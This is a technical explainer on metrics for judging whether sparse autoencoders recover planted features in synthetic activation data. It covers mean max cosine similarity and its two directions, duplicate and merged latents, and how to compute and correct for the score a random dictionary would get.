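# Metrics for scoring how well sparse dictionaries recover planted features

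## What are planted features, and what counts as recovering them?

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions in a vector space, chosen so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates any given data point. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks learn such dictionaries from a network's activations, the vectors that a layer computes as it processes an input. They hope each direction will stand for one feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as mentioning cats or involving algebraic geometry. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions.

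The result is hard to check because nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out that the field therefore relies on proxies, such as how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few of the SAE's outputs. A planted-feature test avoids this problem by using synthetic data. The experimenter chooses some directions (the planted features), mixes them into synthetic activation vectors, trains an SAE on those vectors alone, and compares the learned directions with the planted ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, also used synthetic data because they had no ground truth for features, and later that year Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* applied the test to SAEs.

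Failing a test on planted features is stronger evidence about a method than passing one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call *SynthSAEBench* a lower-bound test because its data satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs by construction, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real language model. An SAE that passes may still fail on a real model, whose activations may not satisfy those assumptions. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy networks that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

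### The data

Most of these experiments build each data point in the same way:

x = c1·f1 + c2·f2 + … + cm·fm

Here f1 to fm are the planted features, which are unit vectors in an n-dimensional space, and the coefficient ci is the strength of feature i in this data point. The coefficients are sparse, meaning that most are zero, and in the standard version none is negative. A cat feature, for example, can be absent, faint or strong. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features in neural networks also add up like this. Synthetic data satisfies it by construction.

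The recipes differ mainly in size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. In the simpler of its two settings, each feature has a 0.00625 chance of being present in a data point, so 20 are present on average, and the strength of each is also drawn at random. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) uses 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight present at a time. The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 present on average. It also includes correlations between features, and hierarchies in which a child feature can appear only alongside its parent.

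All three have features in superposition, meaning that they have far more features than dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so features in superposition have to overlap a little. When one is active, those that overlap with it look faintly active too, an effect that Elhage and colleagues call interference. Sparsity keeps interference tolerable because when only a few features are active at once, any particular pair seldom interferes.

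The standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. In the 16,384-feature benchmark, the absolute cosine between a planted feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. So even a perfect dictionary for those data would have small non-zero cosines between many of its features.

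### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation vector x into a list of mostly zero numbers z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a learned unit with two sets of weights. The latent's row of W_enc and a bias determine when it fires and how strongly. The latent adds its column of W_dec, called its decoder direction, to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. The decoder directions make up the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width.

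Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ while holding z sparse. The older way to do that is a penalty on the sum of the entries of z; a TopK SAE instead keeps only the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. Two numbers then describe the trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input (the same term serves for planted features, so the benchmark above has an L0 of 34). Explained variance is the share of the variation in the data that the reconstruction captures:

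explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average vector every time.

The training objective doesn't include the planted directions, so an SAE that finds them does so as a side effect of reconstructing the data sparsely. Researchers can compute L0 and explained variance on the activations of any network, but they can measure recovery only if they know the planted directions.

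### Order, scale and sign

An SAE that learned every planted feature perfectly could still store them in a different order and at different lengths from the experimenter's list. The direction f1 might be in latent 212, because swapping two directions along with their coefficients leaves every sum unchanged. Doubling f1 and halving its coefficient c1 also leaves their product unchanged. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that every solution has infinitely many equivalents that differ only in order and scale. A recovery score therefore has to match each planted feature to a learned one before comparing them, and it compares them by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

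Penalizing an SAE for missing the planted features is fair only if no very different dictionary could reproduce the same data just as sparsely. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that none can under fairly mild conditions, mainly that two different sparse lists of coefficients never produce the same data point and that the data contain enough varied combinations of features. A dictionary of the right size that fits such data equally sparsely must then match the original up to order and scale, with an error proportional to the noise.

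Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, treat the case closest to SAEs, with unit-length directions and non-negative coefficients. They prove that, on rich enough data, no dictionary can reproduce every point exactly with fewer active directions per input than the planted one. A dictionary with fewer directions in total has to use at least twice as many at once on some inputs. So there is a right answer to look for, but neither theorem guarantees that training an SAE will find it.

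Practice differs on how to treat sign. Some synthetic data have both positive and negative coefficients. For example, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, plant 16 features in 8 dimensions and draw the active coefficients from a Gaussian distribution, which gives negative values half the time. For such data f1 and −f1 are interchangeable, since flipping both the direction and the coefficient changes nothing. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, call this the sign-permutation ambiguity. Four unit-length features can be arranged in 24 orders and given 16 combinations of signs, so the same dictionary has 384 versions. It makes sense to score them all alike by taking the absolute value of the cosine.

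When coefficients cannot be negative, only the 24 orders remain, and a latent that points along −f1 is a mistake because it can only subtract f1 from a reconstruction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a case where this matters. A toy network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues studied had stored two features in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998). An SAE trained on the network's activations learned a single latent for the shared axis. By absolute cosine, this latent matched both features almost perfectly, scoring 0.9997 even for the feature it pointed away from. But it fired every time the feature it pointed along was present and never for the opposite one.

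Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign, as does Plascencia. Song and colleagues drop it, and so do Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, even though the coefficients in their benchmark are non-negative. Peng and colleagues drop it only for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary, and keep it for SAEs, which seems like the right rule. Dropping the sign can only raise a score, though probably not by much unless the data contain near-opposite pairs like Bal's.

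### Three meanings of "recovery"

Papers use "recovery" to mean at least three different things. Most commonly, it means that the dictionary's decoder contains a direction close to the planted one. Peng and colleagues call this direction recovery, and count a planted feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between it and some latent's decoder direction exceeds a chosen cutoff.

A latent may point in the right direction and still fire at the wrong times, because the encoder has its own weights. Peng and colleagues therefore define activation recovery separately, requiring that some latent fire on the inputs that contain the feature and stay silent on the others, up to a tolerance. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise score the dictionary separately from the coefficients that an encoder infers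 with it. Bal's antipodal latent shows how much direction recovery and activation recovery can differ.

They can part in the other direction as well. Suppose that a "dog" feature appears only when an "animal" feature does. An identity that Peng and colleagues discuss then allows this rewriting:

c_animal·f_animal + c_dog·f_dog = (c_animal + c_dog)·f_animal + c_dog·(f_dog − f_animal)

The right-hand side uses the same number of directions, and its coefficients are still non-negative, with each above zero on exactly the same inputs as before. An SAE that learned f_dog − f_animal as its dog direction would therefore reconstruct the data perfectly, and its dog latent would fire exactly when a dog is present. But if the two planted directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the latent's direction and f_dog is only 0.71, so the latent matches the planted feature in when it fires but not in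 direction.

Both questions start from a planted feature and look for a latent, so neither covers the leftover latents. An SAE could contain every planted feature along with a thousand directions that correspond to nothing. On synthetic data the experimenter can set these extra directions aside, but on a real network nobody can tell which they are, and anyone reading the dictionary will try to interpret them along with the rest. A third question is therefore whether the dictionary is free of spurious latents, including duplicates. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure part of this with what they call feature uniqueness. They find the planted feature closest to each latent, count the distinct features found, and divide by the number of latents.

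However it is trained, an SAE with more latents than planted features will have some left over, if only as duplicates or latents that never fire, and a narrower one will miss some features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a width of 4,096 for their 16,384 features, arguing that SAEs for language models are always too narrow as well. At that width, at least 12,288 planted features have no latent of their own.

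### A four-feature example

A dictionary of four latents is small enough to check by hand, and it can already go wrong in several ways. Let f1, f2, f3 and f4 be perpendicular unit vectors in four dimensions, so that there is no superposition to muddy the numbers. An SAE of width four has learned these decoder directions:

- d1 = f1
- d2 = 0.98 f1 + 0.20 f2
- d3 = (f2 + f3) / 1.414
- d4 = f4

All four have length 1 (d2 to within rounding). Since the planted features are perpendicular, the cosine between a latent and a feature is the weight of that feature in the latent.

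| | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| f2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| f3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| f4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

No entry in the table is negative, so whether a score keeps the sign makes no difference here. The table covers only directions, so it doesn't show when each latent fires, even for d4, which points exactly along f4.

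The dictionary has the right width, with four latents for four features, and f4 has a latent to itself. But d1 and d2 both point along f1, with d2 about 11 degrees off. Plascencia calls a feature split when two or more working latents have a cosine of at least 0.95 with it, and f1 meets that definition. The duplicate leaves only one latent for f2 and f3.

Those two features share d3, which lies at 45 degrees to each. In Plascencia's terms, d3 is a merge, a mixture of two planted features that is not close to either. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules, and explain their appeal with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and coins the single word "sidewalktree". If f2 and f3 always appeared together at equal strength, d3 would reproduce the pair exactly, with one active latent instead of two. But when f2 appears alone, the best reconstruction d3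 can give by itself is 0.5 f2 + 0.5 f3, which it produces by firing at 0.71. This recovers only half of f2 and adds an equal amount of f3, which was not in the input.

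## What does mean max cosine similarity measure?

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the cosine between a planted feature and the latent closest to it, averaged over all the planted features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge defined it for SAEs in December 2022, in the interim report from the AI company Conjecture. For planted features f1 to fm and decoder directions d1, d2 and so on, their formula is:

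MMCS = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

It takes three steps to compute:

1. Find the cosine between every planted feature and every decoder direction, which gives a table with one row per feature and one column per latent.
2. Take the largest number in each row.
3. Average those numbers.

Because the formula takes the maximum, the match can be in any column. The formula also works when the SAE has more or fewer latents than there are planted features.

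In the four-feature example, the largest entries in the rows for f1, f2, f3 and f4 are 1, 0.707, 0.707 and 1, so

MMCS = (1 + 0.707 + 0.707 + 1) / 4 = 0.854

That sounds like a dictionary with small errors everywhere, but two of the four matches are exact and the other two are poor.

### The 2022 experiment

Conjecture's team wanted to know whether a plain SAE would find planted features. They thought it might well learn other directions that reconstructed the data just as well. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and built data points that contained five of them on average, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Some features were much more common than others. The team also correlated the features' probabilities of appearing, but agreed when a reader pointed out that, once those probabilities were set, each feature appeared independently of the rest, so no pairs reliably appeared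 together.

The SAE had a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the sum of its activations, known as an L1 penalty:

loss = (1/n) · ‖x − x̂‖² + (α / width) · Σⱼ zⱼ

Here n is the dimension of the data and α sets the strength of the penalty. At a width of 512, the SAE recovered the planted features for α between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. MMCS was poor when the penalty was much weaker, though the SAE could still reconstruct the data well, and too few latents fired when it was much stronger.

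When the team then varied the width, recovery stayed almost complete from 512 to 4,096 latents, with MMCS falling slowly as the dictionary grew. Wider dictionaries also needed a larger α, probably in part because the loss function divides the penalty by the width. At eight times the width, the same α penalizes each unit of activation only an eighth as much. One of the three researchers later called dividing by the width "pretty silly" because it made good settings harder to find than necessary.

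*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (June 2023) reproduced the basic result with public code, and mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. In early 2023, the original team of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge moved on to harder data in *Minor sparse coding update*, using eight planted features per dimension instead of two.

Two features per dimension is an easy case. Korznikov and colleagues criticize earlier synthetic tests in general for this, and so used 32 per dimension in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Plascencia got poor results at only four per dimension, with the same basic type of SAE as in 2022. He trained 200 SAEs under ten combinations of settings, and none recovered all 256 features. He scored each SAE by the median of the best cosines, rather than the mean that MMCS uses, and the average score for each combination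 ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. Training the best group for twice as long moved its median from 0.727 to 0.729. His data were also less sparse, with up to one feature in 32 active at a time, compared with about one in 100 in 2022. His experiments don't separate the effect of lower sparsity from that of more features per dimension. The 2022 result is best read as proof that an L1 SAE can recover planted features, but it gives little evidence of how often one will.

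### The two directions of the score

The average can also run over the latents. One then asks of each latent how close it is to its nearest planted feature:

reverse MMCS = (1/width) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

In the four-feature example this means taking the largest entry in each column of the table, which gives 1, 0.98, 0.707 and 1:

reverse MMCS = (1 + 0.98 + 0.707 + 1) / 4 = 0.922

So the same dictionary scores 0.854 in one direction and 0.922 in the other. The first score loosely resembles recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds. The second loosely resembles precision, the share of items found that are relevant. Recall and precision count only hits and misses, whereas MMCS gives partial credit for a partial match.

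Each direction has its own way of going wrong, which a few changes to the example make plain:

| Dictionary | Planted to learned | Learned to planted |
|---|---|---|
| The example: d1, d2, d3, d4 | 0.854 | 0.922 |
| Without the near-copy d2 | 0.854 | 0.902 |
| With f2 in place of the merged d3 | 0.750 | 0.995 |
| Four copies of f1 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| All four features, plus four copies of d3 | 1.000 | 0.854 |

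A dictionary made up of four copies of f1 gets a perfect score in the learned-to-planted direction, even though it misses three of the four planted features. A dictionary that is half junk can get a perfect score in the planted-to-learned direction if the other half includes every planted feature. A low score in either direction is a bad sign, but a high score is reassuring only if the other score is also high.

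Papers differ in which dictionary they average over. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, write out the 2022 version, which averages over the true features. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) cites the 2022 definition but averages over the learned dictionary. The ambiguity is worse when both dictionaries are learned, since neither is the obvious reference. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in parallel and added a penalty for low MMCS between each pair. Their formula averages over the first SAE of the pair, so swapping the two can change the penalty. *Group-SAE* (2024) warns that the choice of dictionary matters for interpretation and specifies that its figures average over the baseline SAE's features.

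If a paper reports MMCS without its direction, readers cannot tell whether a score of 0.9 means that the SAE found most of the planted features or that most of its latents correspond to planted features.

### Duplicates, merges and missed groups

From here on, MMCS without qualification means the planted-to-learned version. Its weaknesses mostly follow from the maximum in the formula.

Adding a latent can never lower the score, because the maximum over a larger set is at least as large as before. MMCS therefore doesn't penalize duplicates or latents that correspond to no planted feature. Conjecture's report acknowledges part of this when it says that a dictionary may contain "redundant copies of ground truth features, which MMCS fails to account for". The problem affects the report's own result on width. An SAE eight times too wide has 4,096 latents for 512 features, so at least 3,584 are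 surplus. The high MMCS shows that good matches exist among the 4,096, but not whether the rest are dead, duplicated or spurious.

The learned-to-planted score penalizes spurious latents but not duplicates, which can even raise it. In the table above, removing the near-copy d2 lowers the score from 0.922 to 0.902. Detecting duplicates requires a different measure, such as the feature uniqueness score in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench*. In the example, d1 and d2 both have f1 as their closest planted feature, so four latents cover three distinct features and uniqueness is 0.75. Another remedy is to let each latent count as a match only once.

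Merged latents are a more serious problem because MMCS can score them higher than correct ones. The latent d3 has a cosine of 0.707 with both f2 and f3, so it adds 1.414 to the sum of maximum cosines. A latent equal to f2 would add 1 for f2 and nothing for f3. Replacing d3 with f2 therefore lowers the score from 0.854 to 0.750, even though the new dictionary contains three planted features exactly and the old one only two. More generally, a latent that mixes k perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 1/√k with each, so it adds √k to the sum, compared with 1 for a latent that matches one feature exactly.

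Superposition weakens the effect because a missed feature usually has a small cosine with some unrelated latent. For two perpendicular features, a latent that merges them still scores higher than one that matches one feature and misses the other, as long as that accidental cosine is below 0.41.

SAEs do learn such mixtures. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features, where the second could appear only alongside the first. Ideally, the latent would have represented only the first feature, but it also picked up some of the second. Its cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first, which works out to 0.97 for the first, 0.24 for the second, and an MMCS of 0.61. A latent that represented only the first feature would have scored 0.50. The SAE learned the mixture because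 it reduced the reconstruction error. In a case like this, choosing the SAE with the higher MMCS would mean choosing the one whose latent mixes the two features.

The last step, averaging, also hides how recovery varies across features. Suppose that an SAE finds 90 common features exactly but matches ten rare ones only by chance, with a cosine similarity of 0.3 each. Its MMCS is 0.93. An SAE whose closest latent to every feature is about 22 degrees off also scores 0.93, even though it recovers all the features approximately and the first SAE misses all the rare ones.

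Missing the rare features is a realistic failure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al.) gave planted features widely varying frequencies, and three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of them, nearly all from the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The link to frequency was visible only because the paper plotted each feature's best cosine against its frequency. A single average would have been low but would not have shown which features were missed.

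Best cosines can also fall into two clusters. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (June 2023) describes this for SAEs trained on a language model, which were compared with a larger learned dictionary because no planted features were available. One cluster lay near 0.3 and the other near 1, so a mean of, say, 0.6 would be close to the best cosine of hardly any feature.

MMCS can still be useful for comparing methods, as the *Sparse Transformer* experiment shows. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model in which one layer's output is always a sum of eight vectors chosen from 8,192. Those vectors are part of the model's weights, so they can serve as the true directions without anyone planting them. An SAE trained on the layer's output scored 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, scored 0.709 with the same width and the same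 number of active latents. The ranking also held for other sparsity levels and SAE variants. This is good evidence that the transcoder's directions are closer to the true ones, since both methods had the same target vectors and the same number of latents to match them. The score of 0.465 is much harder to interpret by itself, because it could mean that the SAE found a minority of the vectors exactly and the rest not at all, or that it found every one of them poorly.

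Chance also contributes to any mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) score. For instance, Liu reports in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* an MMCS of 0.73 between training runs, which is 2.44 times the random level.

Cosine similarity ignores length. This is harmless for most SAEs, whose decoder directions have length 1 by design, but it can matter elsewhere. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies MMCS to components of a network's weights, where length is part of what the method should recover. It therefore adds a second score, the ratio between the length of each true weight vector and the length of its closest match.

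### Composed features

The best-known case of merged directions comes from Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their data had four features in two pairs, which can be thought of as two colours (red and blue) and two shapes (circle and square). Every data point had exactly one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common.

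Anders and colleagues first trained a toy network, of the kind Elhage and colleagues had studied, to compress these inputs into two dimensions and reconstruct them. The network placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations.

The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals. A typical latent stood for "red circle", with no latent for red or circle alone. When colour and shape always had the same strength, only one of the five SAEs in the main experiment found any planted direction. When the two strengths varied independently, almost all the SAEs learned clean diagonals. Varying the learning rate and the sparsity penalty over two orders of magnitude didn't reliably help, and neither did adding a penalty on latents that pointed in similar directions.

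Each planted direction is 45 degrees from the nearest diagonal, so an SAE that learns the four diagonals has an MMCS of 0.707, whether the average is over planted or learned directions. Four directions drawn at random in a plane would average about 0.72, so a score of 0.707 is not evidence of partial recovery.

Several readers argued in the comments that the SAEs had not failed. Take a data point with a colour and a shape that both have strength 1. An SAE with the planted directions needs two latents to represent it, each firing at 1, for a total activation of 2. An SAE with the diagonals needs only one latent, firing at 1.41. The diagonals are the sparser description, which is what an SAE is meant to find. As one reader put it, the activations contained no information about which axes the experimenters had started from.

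This objection seems right for the equal-strength data. It also holds, more narrowly, when each strength varies uniformly between 0 and 1. Both dictionaries then need two latents for a typical point, but the average total activation is 0.94 with the diagonals and 1.00 with the planted directions, so an L1 penalty still favours the diagonals. In both versions, the low MMCS reflects a poor choice of target as much as a poor SAE.

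In a third version, Anders and colleagues changed the data so that 75% of the points contained a single colour or a single shape, and only 25% contained a pair. A lone colour takes more total activation to represent with diagonals, because it needs two of them. If the network still stores the features at right angles, the average total activation is now about 0.63 with the planted directions and 0.77 with the diagonals, so the planted directions are better by the SAE's own objective. The SAEs found them more often, but not reliably, and no setting of the learning rate or penalty fixed this.

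One reader suspected the tiny scale was to blame. Some of the SAEs had not reached their lowest possible loss, which suggested they were stuck in poor solutions and had too few parameters to escape. In reply, Anders and colleagues reported preliminary signs that larger dictionaries, trained to find larger sets of features, get stuck less often. Another reader pointed to the 2022 experiment, where SAEs with hundreds of latents had recovered nearly all the features.

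Another reason to expect better results in larger cases is that the number of pairs grows faster than the number of features. With two features in each set, there are four features and four possible pairs, so four latents can cover either all the features or all the pairs. With ten in each set, there are 20 features but 100 pairs, so each pair is rare and a dictionary of pairs would need five times as many latents as a dictionary of features.

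The 2022 result doesn't settle the matter because its features did not reliably occur in pairs. Anders and colleagues wondered whether a few very strongly correlated features would bring the problem back even in a large model. They added that the 2022 scores could not show this because they were averages over all features, correlated or not.

Later experiments suggest that correlation alone is not enough to cause merging. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and 11 active on average. An SAE with 11 latents active on average learned every feature exactly. With only five active, every latent was a mixture of features, while with 18 active, some were mixtures but many were still correct. Merging also depends on the SAE's width. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues found that an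 SAE with a latent for each of two correlated features learned both, whereas an SAE with one latent could blend them.

Such blends can be slight enough to leave MMCS almost unchanged. In the four-feature example, d2 has a weight of 0.20 on f2, but its cosine with f1 is still 0.98. If its encoder row points in the same direction, d2 also activates weakly when f2 appears alone.

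## What would a random dictionary score?

A dictionary of random directions still gets a positive MMCS. The score uses the closest latent to each planted feature, and the closest of many random directions usually has a cosine similarity somewhat above zero. The average score of a random dictionary, called the chance level, ranges from below 0.1 to about 0.7 in published settings, so a cosine of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of latents and dimensions.

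### One random direction

Take a planted feature in n dimensions as the north pole of a sphere, and pick a random point on the sphere. The cosine c between the two directions is the height of the point above the equator. The points at height c form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − c²), and the more dimensions there are, the faster its size shrinks towards the pole. Adding up the area of each thin band gives

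density of c ∝ (1 − c²)^((n − 3)/2)

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In higher dimensions the cosines cluster around zero. Their typical size in n dimensions is 1/√n, because the squared cosines between a unit vector and n perpendicular axes add to 1 and so average 1/n. The typical size is 0.35 in 8 dimensions and 0.036 in 768.

### The best of many

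Let F(c) be the probability that a single random latent has a cosine below c. If the latents are independent, the probability that all of them fall below c is F(c) raised to the power of the width. The expected value of the largest cosine is then

chance level = 1 − ∫ F(c)^width dc, with the integral running from −1 to 1

A simpler formula works when n is large. The probability that a random cosine exceeds c is then at most about e^(−nc²/2). Multiplying by the width gives roughly the number of latents beyond c, and setting that number to 1 gives

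chance level ≈ √(2 ln(width) / n)

This estimate is slightly high because the exponential overstates the tail. Korznikov and colleagues used the same exponential to calculate how likely a random dictionary is to contain a latent close to a given feature. For 73,728 random latents in 2,304 dimensions, the size of their SAEs for a small language model, they found that the probability of any latent having a cosine of at least 0.8 with the feature is below 10^−315.

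Width affects the chance level much less than dimension does because it enters through a logarithm. By the simple formula, halving the number of dimensions raises the chance level by 41%. Doubling the chance level through width alone would require raising the number of latents to the fourth power.

Ignoring the sign of the similarity also raises a random dictionary's score. Each random latent can then match a feature with either its own direction or the opposite one, which in high dimensions has almost the same effect as doubling the dictionary's width.

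The table gives chance levels for several settings, calculated for this reference from the exact density. The calculations assume independent latents spread evenly over all dimensions.

| Setting | Latents | Dimensions | Simple formula | Chance, sign kept | Chance, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-feature example | 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
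| Korznikov and colleagues, synthetic data | 3,200 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Conjecture's 2022 experiment | 512 | 256 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| The same, widest SAE | 4,096 | 256 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, recommended width | 4,096 | 768 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| The same, one latent per planted feature | 16,384 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, language model | 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

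The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provides an independent check on one of these figures. Its 16,384 planted features are nearly random directions, although a short optimisation pushed them slightly apart. Their overlap with their closest neighbours is about 0.15, which agrees with the calculation.

The simple formula fails for the two smallest settings. For 16 latents in 8 dimensions, it gives 0.83, while the exact density gives 0.68 even when the sign is ignored.

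### The same score in 8 and in 768 dimensions

Song and colleagues report a matched score of 0.63 for a standard SAE in their 8-dimensional test, but random latents would often match a feature that well. About 7% of random directions in 8 dimensions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.63 with any given feature. With 16 random latents to choose from, about 68% of features would have a match that good.

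In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.63 would be overwhelming evidence that the SAE had learned something about the planted features. A random dictionary with 4,096 latents would score about 0.14, and the probability that a single random direction is as close as 0.63 to a given feature is below 10^−80.

In the 8-dimensional comparison, the 0.63 comes from one-to-one matching, where two features cannot share a latent. Matching can only lower the chance level, because the latent matched to a feature is never closer than the feature's closest latent. The chance level under matching is therefore at most 0.68.

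A crude matching gives a lower bound on the chance score. It pairs the first feature with the closest of the 16 latents, the second with the closest of the remaining 15, and so on until the last feature gets the one latent left. With random directions, these pairs would average about 0.58, and the best possible matching can do no worse. Chance is therefore between about 0.58 and 0.68, and the standard SAE's score of 0.63 is in the middle of that range. That SAE may have learned nothing about the planted directions, or it may have found a few of them and done worse than chance on the rest. The TopK SAE in the same test scored 0.97, far above chance.

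One-to-one matching lowers the score less in larger dictionaries, because a feature whose closest latent is already taken usually has another almost as close. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) computed a matched score of 0.255 for two random dictionaries of 512 directions in 128 dimensions. Without the one-to-one rule, the calculated score is 0.27.

When the SAE has fewer latents than there are planted features, the upper bound depends on the number of features. A matching between 4,096 latents and 16,384 features pairs each latent with a different one of the 16,384 features, so the bound is 0.15 rather than 0.14. For the same reason, the chance level of the learned-to-planted score depends on the number of planted features, not on the SAE's width.

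### Choosing a random reference

The easiest way to get a chance level is to generate a random dictionary of the right size and run the scoring code on it, so that the same sign convention and matching rule apply. Patil and colleagues did this for SAEs trained on neural networks that solve differential equations. They trained three SAEs on each network from different random starting points and matched the decoder directions of each pair one-to-one. The average cosines were between 0.265 and 0.270. Since random dictionaries got 0.255, they concluded that the directions did not reproduce from one training run to the next.

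Their random dictionaries had Gaussian entries, which spreads the directions evenly over the whole space. Real decoder directions may be less spread out. If the activations vary mostly along a few dimensions, an SAE's latents will tend to lie along those dimensions too, so unrelated latents will overlap more than evenly spread ones. Korznikov and colleagues generated some of their random dictionaries with the same covariance as the activations, so the random vectors varied most along the same dimensions as the data. They used these dictionaries as fixed decoders rather than as a reference for recovery scores, but the method would work for either.

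The difference could be large. For random vectors with covariance Σ, the typical squared cosine is roughly tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)², where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The inverse of this ratio is an effective number of dimensions. If 768-dimensional data had an effective dimension of 100, the chance level for 4,096 latents would be about 0.35 instead of 0.13.

Random rotation gives a different kind of reference. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs with 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions, trained on a small language model from different starting points. To measure chance agreement, they randomly rotated one of the two dictionaries. Rotation keeps all the angles within a dictionary, and therefore any clusters and duplicates, but destroys its correspondence with the other dictionary. None of the rotated latents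 reached a cosine of 0.7 with a latent in the other SAE, as expected from the calculated chance level of 0.17.

Randomly rotating the learned dictionary gives the better reference when it has many near-copies, because rotation preserves them. If 1,000 latents point in only 100 distinct directions, they have only about 100 chances to match. Rotation doesn't account for uneven data, since it scatters the latents away from the dimensions along which the activations vary most. A covariance-matched random dictionary accounts for uneven data but not for near-copies. Running both seems sensible when the planted features are not evenly spread.

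Some architectures also limit the highest possible score. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs whose decoder directions have only a few non-zero entries, at positions fixed before training. In the most extreme version for a 512-dimensional layer, each direction has seven. If a target direction spreads its weight evenly over all 512 coordinates, its cosine with any of these directions is at most √(7/512), or 0.12. In an ordinary random dictionary of the same width, 4,096, the closest direction would have an average cosine of 0.16 with the target.

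Such an SAE could therefore score below a Gaussian reference even if every latent represented the right feature. Mendoza-Smith calls the cosine geometrically biased in this case and compares the latents mainly by the inputs on which they fire. The chance level of that comparison depends on how often the latents fire, so the paper includes a reference made of random input sets of the same size. A random dictionary with the same pattern of zeros would be a fairer reference for the cosine, but it would not remove the ceiling.

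### Correcting a score for chance

A simple correction puts the chance level at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

If an SAE finds some features exactly and matches the rest only by chance, the rescaled score is about the share of features it found. When that share is p, the original score is about p + (1 − p) × chance, which rescales to about p. The SAE in the earlier example found 90 features exactly and matched ten with a cosine of 0.3, so its MMCS was 0.93. If the chance level is 0.3, its rescaled score is 0.90.

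On the 8-dimensional test, the correction lowers the standard SAE's score from 0.63 to between −0.2 and 0.1, depending on where the chance level falls in its range. The TopK SAE's score stays above 0.9.

A ratio to the chance level, such as the 2.44 that Liu reports for agreement between training runs, is harder to compare across experiments because the maximum ratio depends on the chance level. A perfect score is 6.7 times chance when chance is 0.15, but about 1.5 times chance when chance is 0.68.

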